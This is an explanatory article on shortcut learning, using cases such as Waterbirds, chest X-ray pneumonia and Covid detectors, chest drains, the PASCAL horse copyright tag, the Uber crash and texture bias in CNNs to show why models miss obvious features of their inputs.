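# Why machine learning systems miss obvious features of their inputs

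## What it means for a model to miss an obvious feature

An image classifier that correctly identifies cows in ordinary photographs can fail on a photograph of a cow on a beach. A person sees that cow as easily as one in a field. The classifier's training photographs showed cows mostly on grass, so its answers came to depend on the grass.

Many kinds of machine learning systems miss obvious features of their inputs. An obvious feature is a property of the input, or a condition the input implies, that most people notice or infer at once. For example, a language model misses an implied condition when it advises a user who wants to wash their car to walk to a nearby car wash, since the car has to get there too.

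*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) includes the cow among many similar cases. Researchers had previously described such failures under separate names, including dataset bias, covariate shift and the Clever Hans effect. Geirhos and colleagues called them all shortcut learning and argued that they were symptoms of a single problem across image recognition, language, game-playing agents and hiring software. The paper is a perspective article with one toy experiment, so its case for a common cause rests mostly on how similar the failures look.

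Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) recounts how careful examination showed that Hans was reading slight facial expressions of the people asking and could not answer when he couldn't see their faces.

### Why the training data leave the rule open

A classifier is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, and returns a score for each possible label. Engineers train it on examples that already have the right labels. The model scores some of these examples, and a loss function turns each result into a penalty. The usual loss function, cross-entropy, gives a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigns to the correct label, so the penalty is close to zero when *p* is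 close to 1 and large when *p* is close to 0. Gradient descent then adjusts each parameter slightly to lower the average penalty *L*, and the process repeats with more examples. Each step replaces the parameters θ with θ − η∇*L*(θ), where η sets the size of the step.

This procedure ignores the reason for a label. A rule that correctly labels a photo of a cow by detecting the grass gets the same low penalty as one that detects the cow. Bell and Wang (2024) point out in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* that infinitely many functions fit any fixed training set perfectly, and developers have only limited control over which one training finds.

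In a toy experiment, Geirhos and colleagues trained a three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three features could be used to solve the task: shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), and position. The network learned to use position. It did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer matched category. Most people would have used shape, but shape and position fit the training pictures equally well. The network's design also mattered, since a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image, could not have learned this position rule.

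A model can score well on held-out data and still miss an obvious feature. The test set is usually a random sample of the same collection as the training set, so its pictures contain the same coincidences. Rules that agree on such a test give different answers only on out-of-distribution data, which differ systematically from the training data.

### Waterbirds and landbirds

Much of the field's vocabulary is easiest to explain with Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of one photo collection and pasting them onto scenery from another. They put 95% of the waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, in front of an ocean or lake and 95% of the landbirds in front of a forest, and gave the rest the opposite background. Of the 4,795 training images, only 56 show a waterbird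 on land.

The bird is the core feature, which determines the right answer whatever the background. The background is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but fails when conditions change. The link between water and the label "waterbird" is a spurious correlation because it holds in these data but not in general. Images whose background matches the label form the majority groups, while waterbirds on land and landbirds on water form the minority groups.

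Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network on these pictures in the standard way. It classified every training image correctly, including the 56 awkward ones. On new images it averaged 97.3%, but in its worst group it got only 60.0% right. The average hides this because it weights each group by its share of the training data. In a separate run, stopped after one pass through the data, the network averaged 93.8% and got 6.7% of its worst group right. A rule based only on the background would score 95% and 0%, so early training had produced something close to that rule, and the network came to rely more on the bird later. The problem persists in recent work. In *Mind the Tail* (2026), models trained on a random selection of Waterbirds images reached 52.3% in the worst group, and random selections with more minority images raised this only to 63.7%.

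Predictivity, meaning how often a feature taken alone gives the right label in the training data, cannot explain why the background influences the model so much compared with the bird. The background's predictivity is 0.95, while the bird's is 1 because the species decides the label. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) therefore adds a second quantity, availability, which is how easily a given model can extract and use a feature, regardless of how well the feature predicts the label. Both affect reliance, which is how much the model's output changes when one feature changes and the rest stay fixed. To measure reliance on the background, one would keep the bird, replace the lake with a forest, and see how much the score changes.

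Hermann and colleagues trained networks on versions of Waterbirds in which the bird's predictivity stayed at 0.99 while the background's varied. As the background became more predictive, accuracy rose on images where bird and background agreed and fell on images where they conflicted. Both effects were much larger than for a statistically optimal classifier, which weighs each feature by its predictive value alone. From this excess they inferred, by elimination, that the background was the more available feature. Direct manipulation supports the inference, since accuracy on the conflicting images rose when they made the bird larger or removed patches or colour from the background. Predictivity and availability are harder to separate in practice than in theory. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut's measured availability rose with its correlation with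 the right label. Mathematical accounts of why an available feature is used instead of a better one are called simplicity bias (training settles on simple rules before, or instead of, complex ones) and gradient starvation (one feature loses its learning signal because another already classifies the examples correctly).

The terms overlap in the literature, so Steinmann and colleagues propose a taxonomy, using the same birds as their example. They define a spurious correlation as a property of the data, and say a shortcut occurs only when a model bases its decisions on one. (Many researchers also call the feature itself a shortcut.) Some spurious correlations come from the world, since waterbirds do spend more time near water. Others come from how people collected the data. If only the waterbird pictures carried a photographer's signature, for example, the signature would predict the label.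 A confounder, in the causal sense, is a common cause. A bird's characteristics determine both where it lives and its correct label, so they confound background and label. Machine learning papers often use "confounder" to mean the shortcut instead, which Steinmann and colleagues advise against. They use "Clever Hans behaviour" to mean the use of a shortcut.

No formal definition is generally accepted, as *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) offers one in which, during training, the spurious feature carries information about the answer that the core feature lacks, but after deployment the spurious feature carries none. This definition suits tasks in which the core feature only partly determines the answer. Taken strictly, it does not cover Waterbirds, where the species fully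 determines the label and the background can add information only for a model that recognizes the bird imperfectly.

### Absent, unused or outweighed

A model that misclassifies the bird may have failed in any of three ways. It may not encode the bird, meaning that its activations (the numbers its layers compute between input and output) contain no information about it. It may encode the bird but not use it, meaning that the information has no effect on the answer. Or it may use the bird but give more weight to the background.

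A deliberately crude scoring rule makes the difference concrete. Let *b* be +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, let *g* be +1 for water and −1 for land, and let the model answer "waterbird" whenever the score

*s* = *u*·*b* + *v*·*g*

is positive. The weights *u* and *v* stand for its reliance on bird and background. The margin, which is how strongly the score favours the right answer, equals *u* + *v* in the majority groups and *u* − *v* in the minority groups. With *u* = 0 the bird has no influence, and from outside nobody can tell whether the model fails to encode it or leaves it unused. With *u* = 1 and *v* = 2 the bird does count, yet a waterbird on land gets a margin of −1 and the wrong label.

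Real networks do not combine their features this simply, but the rule helps interpret the Waterbirds result. A network that used only the background would get almost nothing right in its worst group. The fully trained network got 60% right, so the bird had some influence, but the background probably outweighed it on many of the images the network got wrong.

Finding out whether a feature is missing from a model or present but unused requires looking inside the model. Researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier, to detect the feature in the model's activations. Changes in an answer's probability from layer to layer can also provide a clue. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (2026) describes a case in which PaliGemma, a vision-language model (one that takes images and text and answers in text), wrongly answered that a dog was not wearing a clearly visible collar. The probability of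 the correct answer, "Yes", rose through the first ten layers and dropped sharply at layer 14. The early layers may have contained some trace of the collar that was outweighed in later layers. But a general bias towards "Yes" in the early layers would produce the same pattern, and a single picture can't rule that out.

### Obvious to people, and two senses of attention

Calling a feature "obvious" reflects a person's judgement rather than a property of the data. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". Steinmann and colleagues point out that if the aim of the bird task were to sort pictures by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird the spurious one, even though every pixel stayed the same. Bell and Wang looked at how 287 machine learning papers justify calling a correlation spurious. The most common reason, given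 in 44% of the papers, was that the correlation does not carry over to new data. Another 36% appealed to relevance, 28% to harm and 18% to what a person would use, with some papers giving several reasons. Only 4% relied on causation, which is how statisticians define the term. None of these judgements reaches the model unless the examples, the loss or the design of the network happen to convey it.

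In the everyday sense, a model pays no attention to the bird if its answers hardly depend on it. "Attention" is also the name of a mechanism in transformers, the networks behind current language models. Transformers cut the input into tokens (pieces of words, or patches of an image), and at each layer a token takes in a weighted mixture of other tokens. Token *i* receives the sum over *j* of α<sub>ij</sub>·*x*<sub>j</sub>*W*, where the attention weight α<sub>ij</sub> is the proportion of token *j* in the mixture, *x*<sub>j</sub> holds the content of token *j*, and *W* is a learned matrix. A token with a large weight still contributes almost nothing if its *x*<sub>j</sub>*W* is close to zero.

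Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, found image patches, mostly in uninformative background, that received high attention weights whatever the text was about. Blocking the model's access to those patches hardly changed its performance, while blocking the same number of random patches hurt it considerably. Models can also fail when their attention weights are concentrated on the relevant object. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examined 100 failures of LLaVA-1.5 and found this pattern in about 15% of them. For example, the model could answer "No" when asked whether there was a chair, even though the weights were concentrated on the chair alone.

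An older debate, over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions, is less settled. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, showed that attention weights often correlated only weakly with other measures of a word's importance, and that very different weights could give nearly the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that such tests do not rule attention out as an explanation. Most of this debate concerned an earlier type of network with a single attention mechanism, as *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out, so its conclusions do not automatically apply to transformers. To find out what a model relies on, one has to change something and observe the output, as Kang and colleagues did in their blocking experiment, which applies directly to transformers.

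### Removing a cue, setting cues in conflict, comparing a pair

The simplest such change is to remove a cue. If the background is blanked out, the crude rule becomes *s* = *u*·*b*, which gives the right answer whenever *u* is above zero. Success then shows that the model can use the bird when nothing competes with it, while a drop in accuracy suggests that its answers had relied on the background. Removing the core feature can be just as informative. Geirhos and colleagues mention a network that labelled a lush, empty hillside as a herd of grazing sheep, which shows that scenery alone was enough to produce the label. However, a picture with a missing region resembles nothing in the training data, so part of any drop in accuracy may come from the picture's unfamiliarity. A model may also fall back on another shortcut that nobody thought to remove.

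A cue-conflict test uses inputs in which two features point to different answers. In a picture of a pelican in a bamboo forest, for example, the bird points to "waterbird" and the background to "landbird". The model's answer shows which feature it follows, and researchers can show people the same pictures for comparison. But the answer cannot show that the model failed to register the other feature. A model that gives the bird no weight (*u* = 0) and one that gives it less weight than the background (*u* = 1, *v* = 2) both call the pelican a landbird.

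In a paired test, two nearly identical inputs differ only in the fact that should change the answer. For example, both pictures show the same forest and a bird in the same pose, but the bird is a gull in one and a thrush in the other. Under the crude rule, the score changes by 2*u* whatever the value of *v*, so this test comes closest to measuring reliance on the bird. The experimenter needs to see the score, because a model that gives the bird less weight than the forest labels both pictures "landbird", just as a model that does not use the bird at all would. In a real network, the result holds only for that pair and that forest, since reliance on the bird may vary with the scene.

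The same technique can vary a cue that should make no difference. *The Illusion of Grounding* (2026) gives vision-language models an image together with documents, in pairs of prompts that differ only in the answer stated in the text, so a consistent difference in output must come from that statement. It also classes errors made with no document present as perceptual, and puts errors that repeat a document's false claim in a separate class. This distinguishes cases where the model misreads the image from cases where it follows the text over the image, although the sorting uses fixed rules that nobody has checked against human judgement.

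## Case reports from medicine, photo collections and roads

Unlike Waterbirds, which was built to contain a shortcut, hospital archives and photo collections contain shortcuts that nobody intended. Researchers have often found them only after a model had learned to use them. Many of the best-documented cases involve chest X-rays, because X-rays from other hospitals are a readily available source of new test data.

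### Pneumonia detectors that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and Indiana University's patient care network. They trained a convolutional network on X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai, then tested it on other patients from those two hospitals and on the Indiana X-rays. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The network reached 0.931 on patients from the two training hospitals but only 0.815 on the Indiana X-rays.

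Much of the higher figure probably came from recognising the hospital. At Mount Sinai 34.2% of the X-rays were labelled "pneumonia", compared with 1.2% at NIH. If one picks a random X-ray with pneumonia and a random one without it from the combined test set, there is a roughly 73% chance that the first comes from Mount Sinai and the second from NIH. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient gets all of these pairs right. It ties patients from the same hospital, and a tie counts as half right, so its AUC should be about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule, which ignores the contents of the X-ray. Within a single hospital, where the rule is useless, their network scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. Networks trained on only one of the hospitals did about as well at that hospital. The signs a radiologist looks for, such as cloudy areas in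 the lungs, therefore contributed less than a score of 0.931 suggests.

The researchers trained a second network to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from NIH and Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. But the network didn't need the token, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, on average about 36 of them were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Differences in equipment, image processing or file compression could leave traces of the hospital throughout an image.

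A network can identify the hospital, but this does not prove that the pneumonia detector did so. Zech and colleagues tested this with training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, that differed only in how many of the pneumonia cases came from each hospital. When 5% of the patients at each hospital had pneumonia, the network scored 0.739 on the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on the training hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. The total number of cases was the same, so the link between hospital and disease caused the change.

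With the natural data, it was less clear that the shortcut hurt performance outside the training hospitals. The network trained on both hospitals did no worse in Indiana than the networks trained on one, which scored 0.725 and 0.756. The shortcut may have inflated the score at the training hospitals more than it hurt performance elsewhere. Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so its figures are imprecise. Using data from a single hospital doesn't remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, pneumonia was more common on the inpatient wards than in the emergency department, and a network could tell the two departments' portable X-rays apart with 100% accuracy.

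### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

A pneumothorax is a pocket of air between the lung and the chest wall that collapses part or all of the lung. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube, called a chest drain, to let the air out. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network trained on NIH's public archive of 112,120 X-rays to detect pneumothorax and other conditions. A radiologist who reviewed its errors noticed that many of the pneumothorax cases it missed had no drain.

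The radiologist then marked which pneumothorax cases in the test set had drains, and 80% did. The network's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. A patient with a drain has already been diagnosed and treated. The network was therefore weakest on the patients who most needed it, because an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared patients with and without drains instead of testing the network at another hospital. This comparison is weaker evidence than Zech's experiment because doctors may be more likely to put drains into patients with a large pneumothorax, which would be easier to detect anyway, and nobody edited the drains out of the images to check whether the network relied on them. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) adds some support from CheXpert, another large X-ray archive. Pneumothorax detectors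 performed differently for men and women in that archive, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers balanced the data so that drains were equally common in both sexes.

These cases only loosely fit the idea of an obvious feature. An untrained person would miss many pneumothoraces but could easily see a tube. Zech and colleagues discussed the same problem and noted that a network may learn to detect the obvious tube instead of the subtler disease. In the case of the cow on the beach, by contrast, the core feature is the obvious one.

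### Covid-19 detectors

In 2020 many researchers published networks that seemed to detect Covid-19 from chest X-rays almost perfectly. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) investigated whether such systems had learned shortcuts. The team first had to rebuild the systems because researchers had shared instructions for making their models rather than the trained models, DeGrave told Physics World (*Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*).

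The original developers had often taken X-rays of Covid patients from one source and X-rays of everyone else from another. DeGrave and colleagues did the same, combining 408 images of Covid patients, mostly cropped from scientific publications, with the NIH archive. Any consistent difference between the two sources then predicted the label perfectly. Their network's AUC was 0.992 on new images from the same sources but 0.76 on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the network lost about half of its advantage over guessing. They also trained networks on the Valencian X-rays, where images with and without Covid came from the same region. These networks did no better, and their AUC fell from 0.995 on Valencian X-rays to 0.70 on the first collection.

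To find out which cues the networks used, DeGrave and colleagues made saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributed to the answer. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the letters that mark left and right, arrows drawn on the image, and the image's edges. The researchers then swapped the left-right markers between a Covid patient's X-ray and a healthy patient's. The model's estimated probability that the healthy patient had Covid rose from about one in a million to about one in two. The probability for the Covid patient fell but stayed above 98%, so the model also used other cues. Swapping random patches of the same size had much smaller effects. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to be in the Covid pictures, also raised the estimate.

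The researchers considered other explanations for the drop in Valencia. Simpler networks showed it too. It also remained when they counted a Valencian X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of Covid in it, so the network wasn't failing merely because some infected patients had normal-looking lungs. They concluded that only a minority of the performance came from real signs of disease. The exact share is uncertain because the networks could also use some of the same shortcuts in Valencia, such as the patient's position, so even an AUC of 0.76 may overstate how well they detected the disease.

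How people assemble a collection matters. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested whether image sharpness and contrast predicted the label in four Covid collections. Both did in COVIDx, which computer scientists had assembled, but neither did in the three collections curated by medical professionals, though those could still contain other cues. A review a year into the pandemic found a lack of Covid imaging models fit for clinical use, and *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcut learning as one major reason.

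### Medical models in 2025 and 2026

The chest drain problem also affects newer systems than the networks in which researchers first found it. Many of these systems build on CLIP, a method that trains a model to match images with their written descriptions. The model can then classify a new image by comparing it with phrases such as "pneumothorax". *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) tested how such models respond to drains on 25,596 images from the NIH archive. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) reports that several CLIP-based models showed much the same pattern as the older networks and that their confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. It also describes a comparison across four X-ray archives in which no network design was consistently robust to a change of archive. Janizek similarly told Physics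 World that changing the design of the Covid models had a limited effect, while changing the data had a large one.

Other recent work strengthens the drain cue on purpose to test remedies. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) uses training sets built so that 75% of the pneumothorax cases have a drain. Such a study can show whether a remedy works, but it gives little evidence of how often the problem arises on its own. It also shows that audits are difficult when the data lacks the necessary labels. CheXpert doesn't record which patients have drains, so the researchers had to train a separate network to find them, and that network was imperfect, with an AUC of 0.84 on a test of 60 images.

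*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that general-purpose and medical vision-language models can have good average accuracy even when their performance collapses on particular diagnoses. The finding held on a pneumothorax collection in which a radiologist had outlined the air pocket in each positive image, so poor labels do not explain it. But the collapse need not come from a shortcut in the image, since some vision-language models can answer questions without using the image at all.

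Developers now often adapt one large pre-trained model to many medical tasks, and *SHORTKIT-ML* warns that a shortcut in the original model can carry over to all of them. Methods for finding and correcting shortcuts exist, but *Ensuring medical AI safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) notes that they often require a lot of labelling by medical experts. The recent studies suggest that the problem seen in the older cases has not been solved. However, they mostly examine research models on public archives and do not establish how often the products that hospitals use today fail in this way.

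### The photographer's tag

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers used for years to compare image classifiers. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) studied two classifiers that were almost equally good at finding horses in these photographs. One, a neural network, scored 81.60 out of 100. The other scored 80.45 using Fisher vectors, an older method that summarises small patches of an image and passes the summaries to a linear classifier.

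The scores gave no reason for suspicion, so the researchers looked at how each classifier arrived at its answers. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the classifier's score for "horse" and works backwards through the calculation. At each step it divides the score among the inputs that contributed to it, until every pixel *p* has a share *R*<sub>p</sub>. The shares add up to the original score:

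Σ<sub>p</sub> *R*<sub>p</sub> = *f*(*x*)

Here *f*(*x*) is the score for image *x*. Colouring each pixel by its share gives a heatmap. The neural network's heatmap was brightest on the horse and its rider. The Fisher vector classifier's heatmap was brightest in the lower left corner, where a small line of text named the photo's source.

The researchers checked the photographs and found similar tags on about 20% of the horse pictures. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) explains that the images came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, where horse pictures very often carried a copyright mark. The test pictures came from the same collection, so using the tag raised the test score too.

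A heatmap only suggests what a classifier uses, so Lapuschkin and colleagues edited the pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse photo, the Fisher vector classifier no longer labelled it a horse, while the neural network's prediction stayed the same. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it a horse. Without the tag, the horse itself was evidently not enough for that classifier to apply the label.

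Most of the horse pictures had no tag, and the classifier had other ways to recognise them. Sorting the heatmaps into groups by similarity revealed four strategies. Two relied on the tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones. A third relied on hurdles and other surroundings of show jumping, and the fourth on the horse and rider. The same sorting showed that the neural network identified aeroplanes partly by the plain blue strips that the software added at the edges to make pictures square.

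Lapuschkin and colleagues offer several reasons why the two classifiers treated horses differently. The Fisher vector method summarizes different areas of the picture separately, which makes it easy to give weight to something that always appears in the same corner. The photo collection is also small and not very varied. The neural network had already trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection that includes several horse-like animals, so it had learned features that did not depend on the tag. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers did not vary the factors one at a time.

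### The Uber crash

Not every failure to act on something obvious comes from training. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car under the control of Uber's automated driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and had tracked her until it hit her. Its logs show how the system labelled her and where it expected her to go:

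| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
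| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

A person watching the road would have seen something moving steadily across it. The system lost that information because it discarded an object's tracking history whenever the object's label changed. When a label lasted long enough for a new history to build up, the system predicted that the object would move as its type normally does, which for vehicles and bicycles meant following the lane. The design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, which the NTSB gives as a reason the system never labelled her a pedestrian.

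The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to avoid the crash without braking harder than its design allowed. The design also delayed any emergency response by one second, because Uber worried about false alarms, and ruled out hard braking that would make a collision less severe but not prevent it. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking. In Volvo's simulations, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the speed at impact to under 10 mph in the other three. The human operator, who was supposed to intervene, had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for most of the last six seconds.

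The unstable labels are the part of the Uber crash most likely to reflect learned behaviour. The logs record the labels but not the reasons for them, so they can't show whether the system relied on a shortcut, such as the bicycle beside the pedestrian. Engineers had written the rules that kept the car from slowing down when the label was uncertain. Uber later changed the system to keep an object's history when its label changes, which should make unstable labels much less dangerous even if the classifier stays the same. The system had the relevant information before the crash but left most of it unused, largely because of ordinary software design.

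### The tank story

The best-known case probably never happened. In the usual version, the US Army trains a neural network to find tanks in photographs. The network seems to work well until someone discovers that all the pictures with tanks were taken on cloudy days and all the others on sunny days, so it has only learned to recognise the weather.

*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* compares many contradictory tellings of the story. In some the network looks for hidden tanks, and in others it distinguishes American tanks from Russian ones. Depending on the version, it actually relies on the clouds, the angle of the shadows or the way a laboratory developed the film. A version printed in 1992, which *Detecting Tanks* quotes, already calls the story a "legend". Nobody has found an original report. The most likely source is a question the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a conference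 in the 1960s about whether an early network might have learned a difference in brightness. According to *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, the researchers had built their training data in a way that avoided the problem.

Real experiments can also change in the retelling. A well-known classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* points out that its makers deliberately trained a bad classifier to see whether people would notice the fault, yet Lapuschkin and colleagues list it among their examples of models learning the wrong thing.

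### What case reports leave out

A well-documented case shows that a failure can happen, but not how often. Researchers are more likely to report a classifier that mistakes a car for a horse than one that works as intended, and nobody counts the models they checked without finding a problem. Even Zech and colleagues found that models did clearly better on images from the hospitals they were trained on in only three of five comparisons.

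Case reports are also weak evidence about causes, because a dataset that nobody designed as a test differs from others in many ways at once. To show that the link between hospital and disease mattered, Zech and colleagues had to build new training sets in which only that link changed. The reports covered here include no equivalent experiment for the horse tag or the chest drain, so it remains uncertain why the models relied on those cues rather than others.

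Failures that nobody has noticed are the hardest gap to fill. Nobody noticed the horse tags for almost a decade, even though many researchers used the collection. Zech and colleagues didn't discover that X-rays from Mount Sinai's emergency department had inverted colours until they looked through the images by hand. Audits usually compare groups that hospitals already record, such as men and women. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that these comparisons cannot reveal failures linked to image properties missing from the records.

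Automatic searches sometimes help. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues grouped pneumothorax images by the network's internal activations, drains appeared in 84% of the images in a group with few errors and 17% of those in a group with many. The same method did not separate the relevant groups in a collection of bone X-rays. Someone also has to look at the groups and recognise what their members have in common, and experts can overlook obvious features, as the radiologists who missed a gorilla in a lung scan did.

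## Image classifiers tested with altered pictures

Experiments that change one property of a picture at a time come closer to isolating the cause of a failure than most case reports do. Lapuschkin and colleagues did this on a small scale when they added a horse photographer's tag to a picture of a sports car. Other teams have used thousands of pictures and altered the surface of an object, its background or the things around it.

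### A cat with an elephant's skin

People, including young children, name objects mainly by their shape, and they easily recognise a cat in a line drawing that shows no fur. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested whether convolutional networks (CNNs) also identify objects by shape.

The researchers started with 160 photographs of objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, bottle and truck. They also collected 48 pictures of textures, such as elephant skin or many bottles side by side. They kept only pictures that all four networks in the study classified correctly. They then combined the two sets with neural style transfer, a technique that gives one picture the fine patterns of another while roughly preserving its contours. One of the 1,280 resulting images has the outline of a cat and the skin of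 an elephant. ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9% for this image, and no kind of cat was among its top three predictions.

Ten people saw each picture for a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions said that there was no right or wrong answer. The researchers set aside answers that matched neither cue and calculated how often the rest followed shape:

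shape share = *n*<sub>shape</sub> / (*n*<sub>shape</sub> + *n*<sub>texture</sub>)

The share was 95.9% for people and 22.1% for ResNet-50. The other three networks scored between 17.2% and 42.9%.

To see whether the training data caused this, the team repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures had a shape share of 81%. On ordinary photographs, its five best guesses included the right label 82.6% of the time. A network trained on ordinary photographs scored only 16.4% by the same measure on the repainted ones. The network's design therefore did not prevent it from learning shape.

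Another result suggests why ordinary training doesn't encourage networks to learn shape. A modified network that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels, with no information about how they fitted together, scored 70.0% on ordinary photographs by the same five-guess measure. When trained and tested on repainted photographs, it scored only 10.0%. Tiny patches are enough to label most ImageNet photographs, so a network can greatly reduce its training loss without learning any object's outline.

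### Taking away one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute this conclusion in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the borrowed textures also carry colours and pieces of contour, so a network that answers "chair" may have recognised parts of chairs. Style transfer also spreads the texture over the whole picture, while the shape takes up only part of it. The icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have steered them towards shape.

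Their broader objection is that a cue-conflict test measures which cue wins, and this can differ from how much a network relies on each cue in ordinary photographs. The crude scoring rule used earlier for birds and backgrounds shows how. Let *b* now stand for shape and *g* for texture, and let *k* be the amount of texture in the picture, with *k* = 1 in an ordinary photograph:

*s* = *u*·*b* + *k*·*v*·*g*

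A network with *u* = 3 and *v* = 4 follows texture whenever shape and texture conflict, but if the texture is missing (*k* = 0), it still gets every picture right by using shape. A network with *u* = 3 and *v* = 2 gives shape more weight, but it also follows texture once *k* is above 1.5, which could happen when the texture fills the background.

Burgert and colleagues therefore weakened one cue at a time in 800 photographs of the same 16 categories. To disrupt the overall outline, they cut each photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the squares. A 6 by 6 grid, with squares about 37 pixels wide, also broke up the parts of the object. A filter that smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges reduced texture, and converting the picture to greyscale removed colour. Twenty people did the same task, this time choosing from written category names. The table shows how much of their original accuracy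 people and some of the networks kept:

| | Outline disrupted | Parts broken up | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5% | 21.7% | 76.1% | 85.9% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
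| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The basic ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy when objects were cut into small squares than when their surfaces were smoothed. The squares kept nearly all the texture, so texture alone was not enough to classify most of these pictures. Burgert and colleagues concluded that such networks rely mainly on local shape, meaning the contours of an object's parts.

The comparison between columns is uncertain because the operations differ in strength. By the researchers' measurements, the filter left about half of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. A stronger filter might have caused a larger drop. Shuffling also adds a grid of false edges. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their operations remove cues only partly and leave artefacts.

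The two teams also define texture differently. Geirhos and colleagues counted a mass of bottles as a texture, while Burgert and colleagues count the contour of each bottle as local shape. Both sets of results are consistent with a network that relies heavily on small details, such as a patch of fur or the edge of a wheel, and uses their arrangement less than people do.

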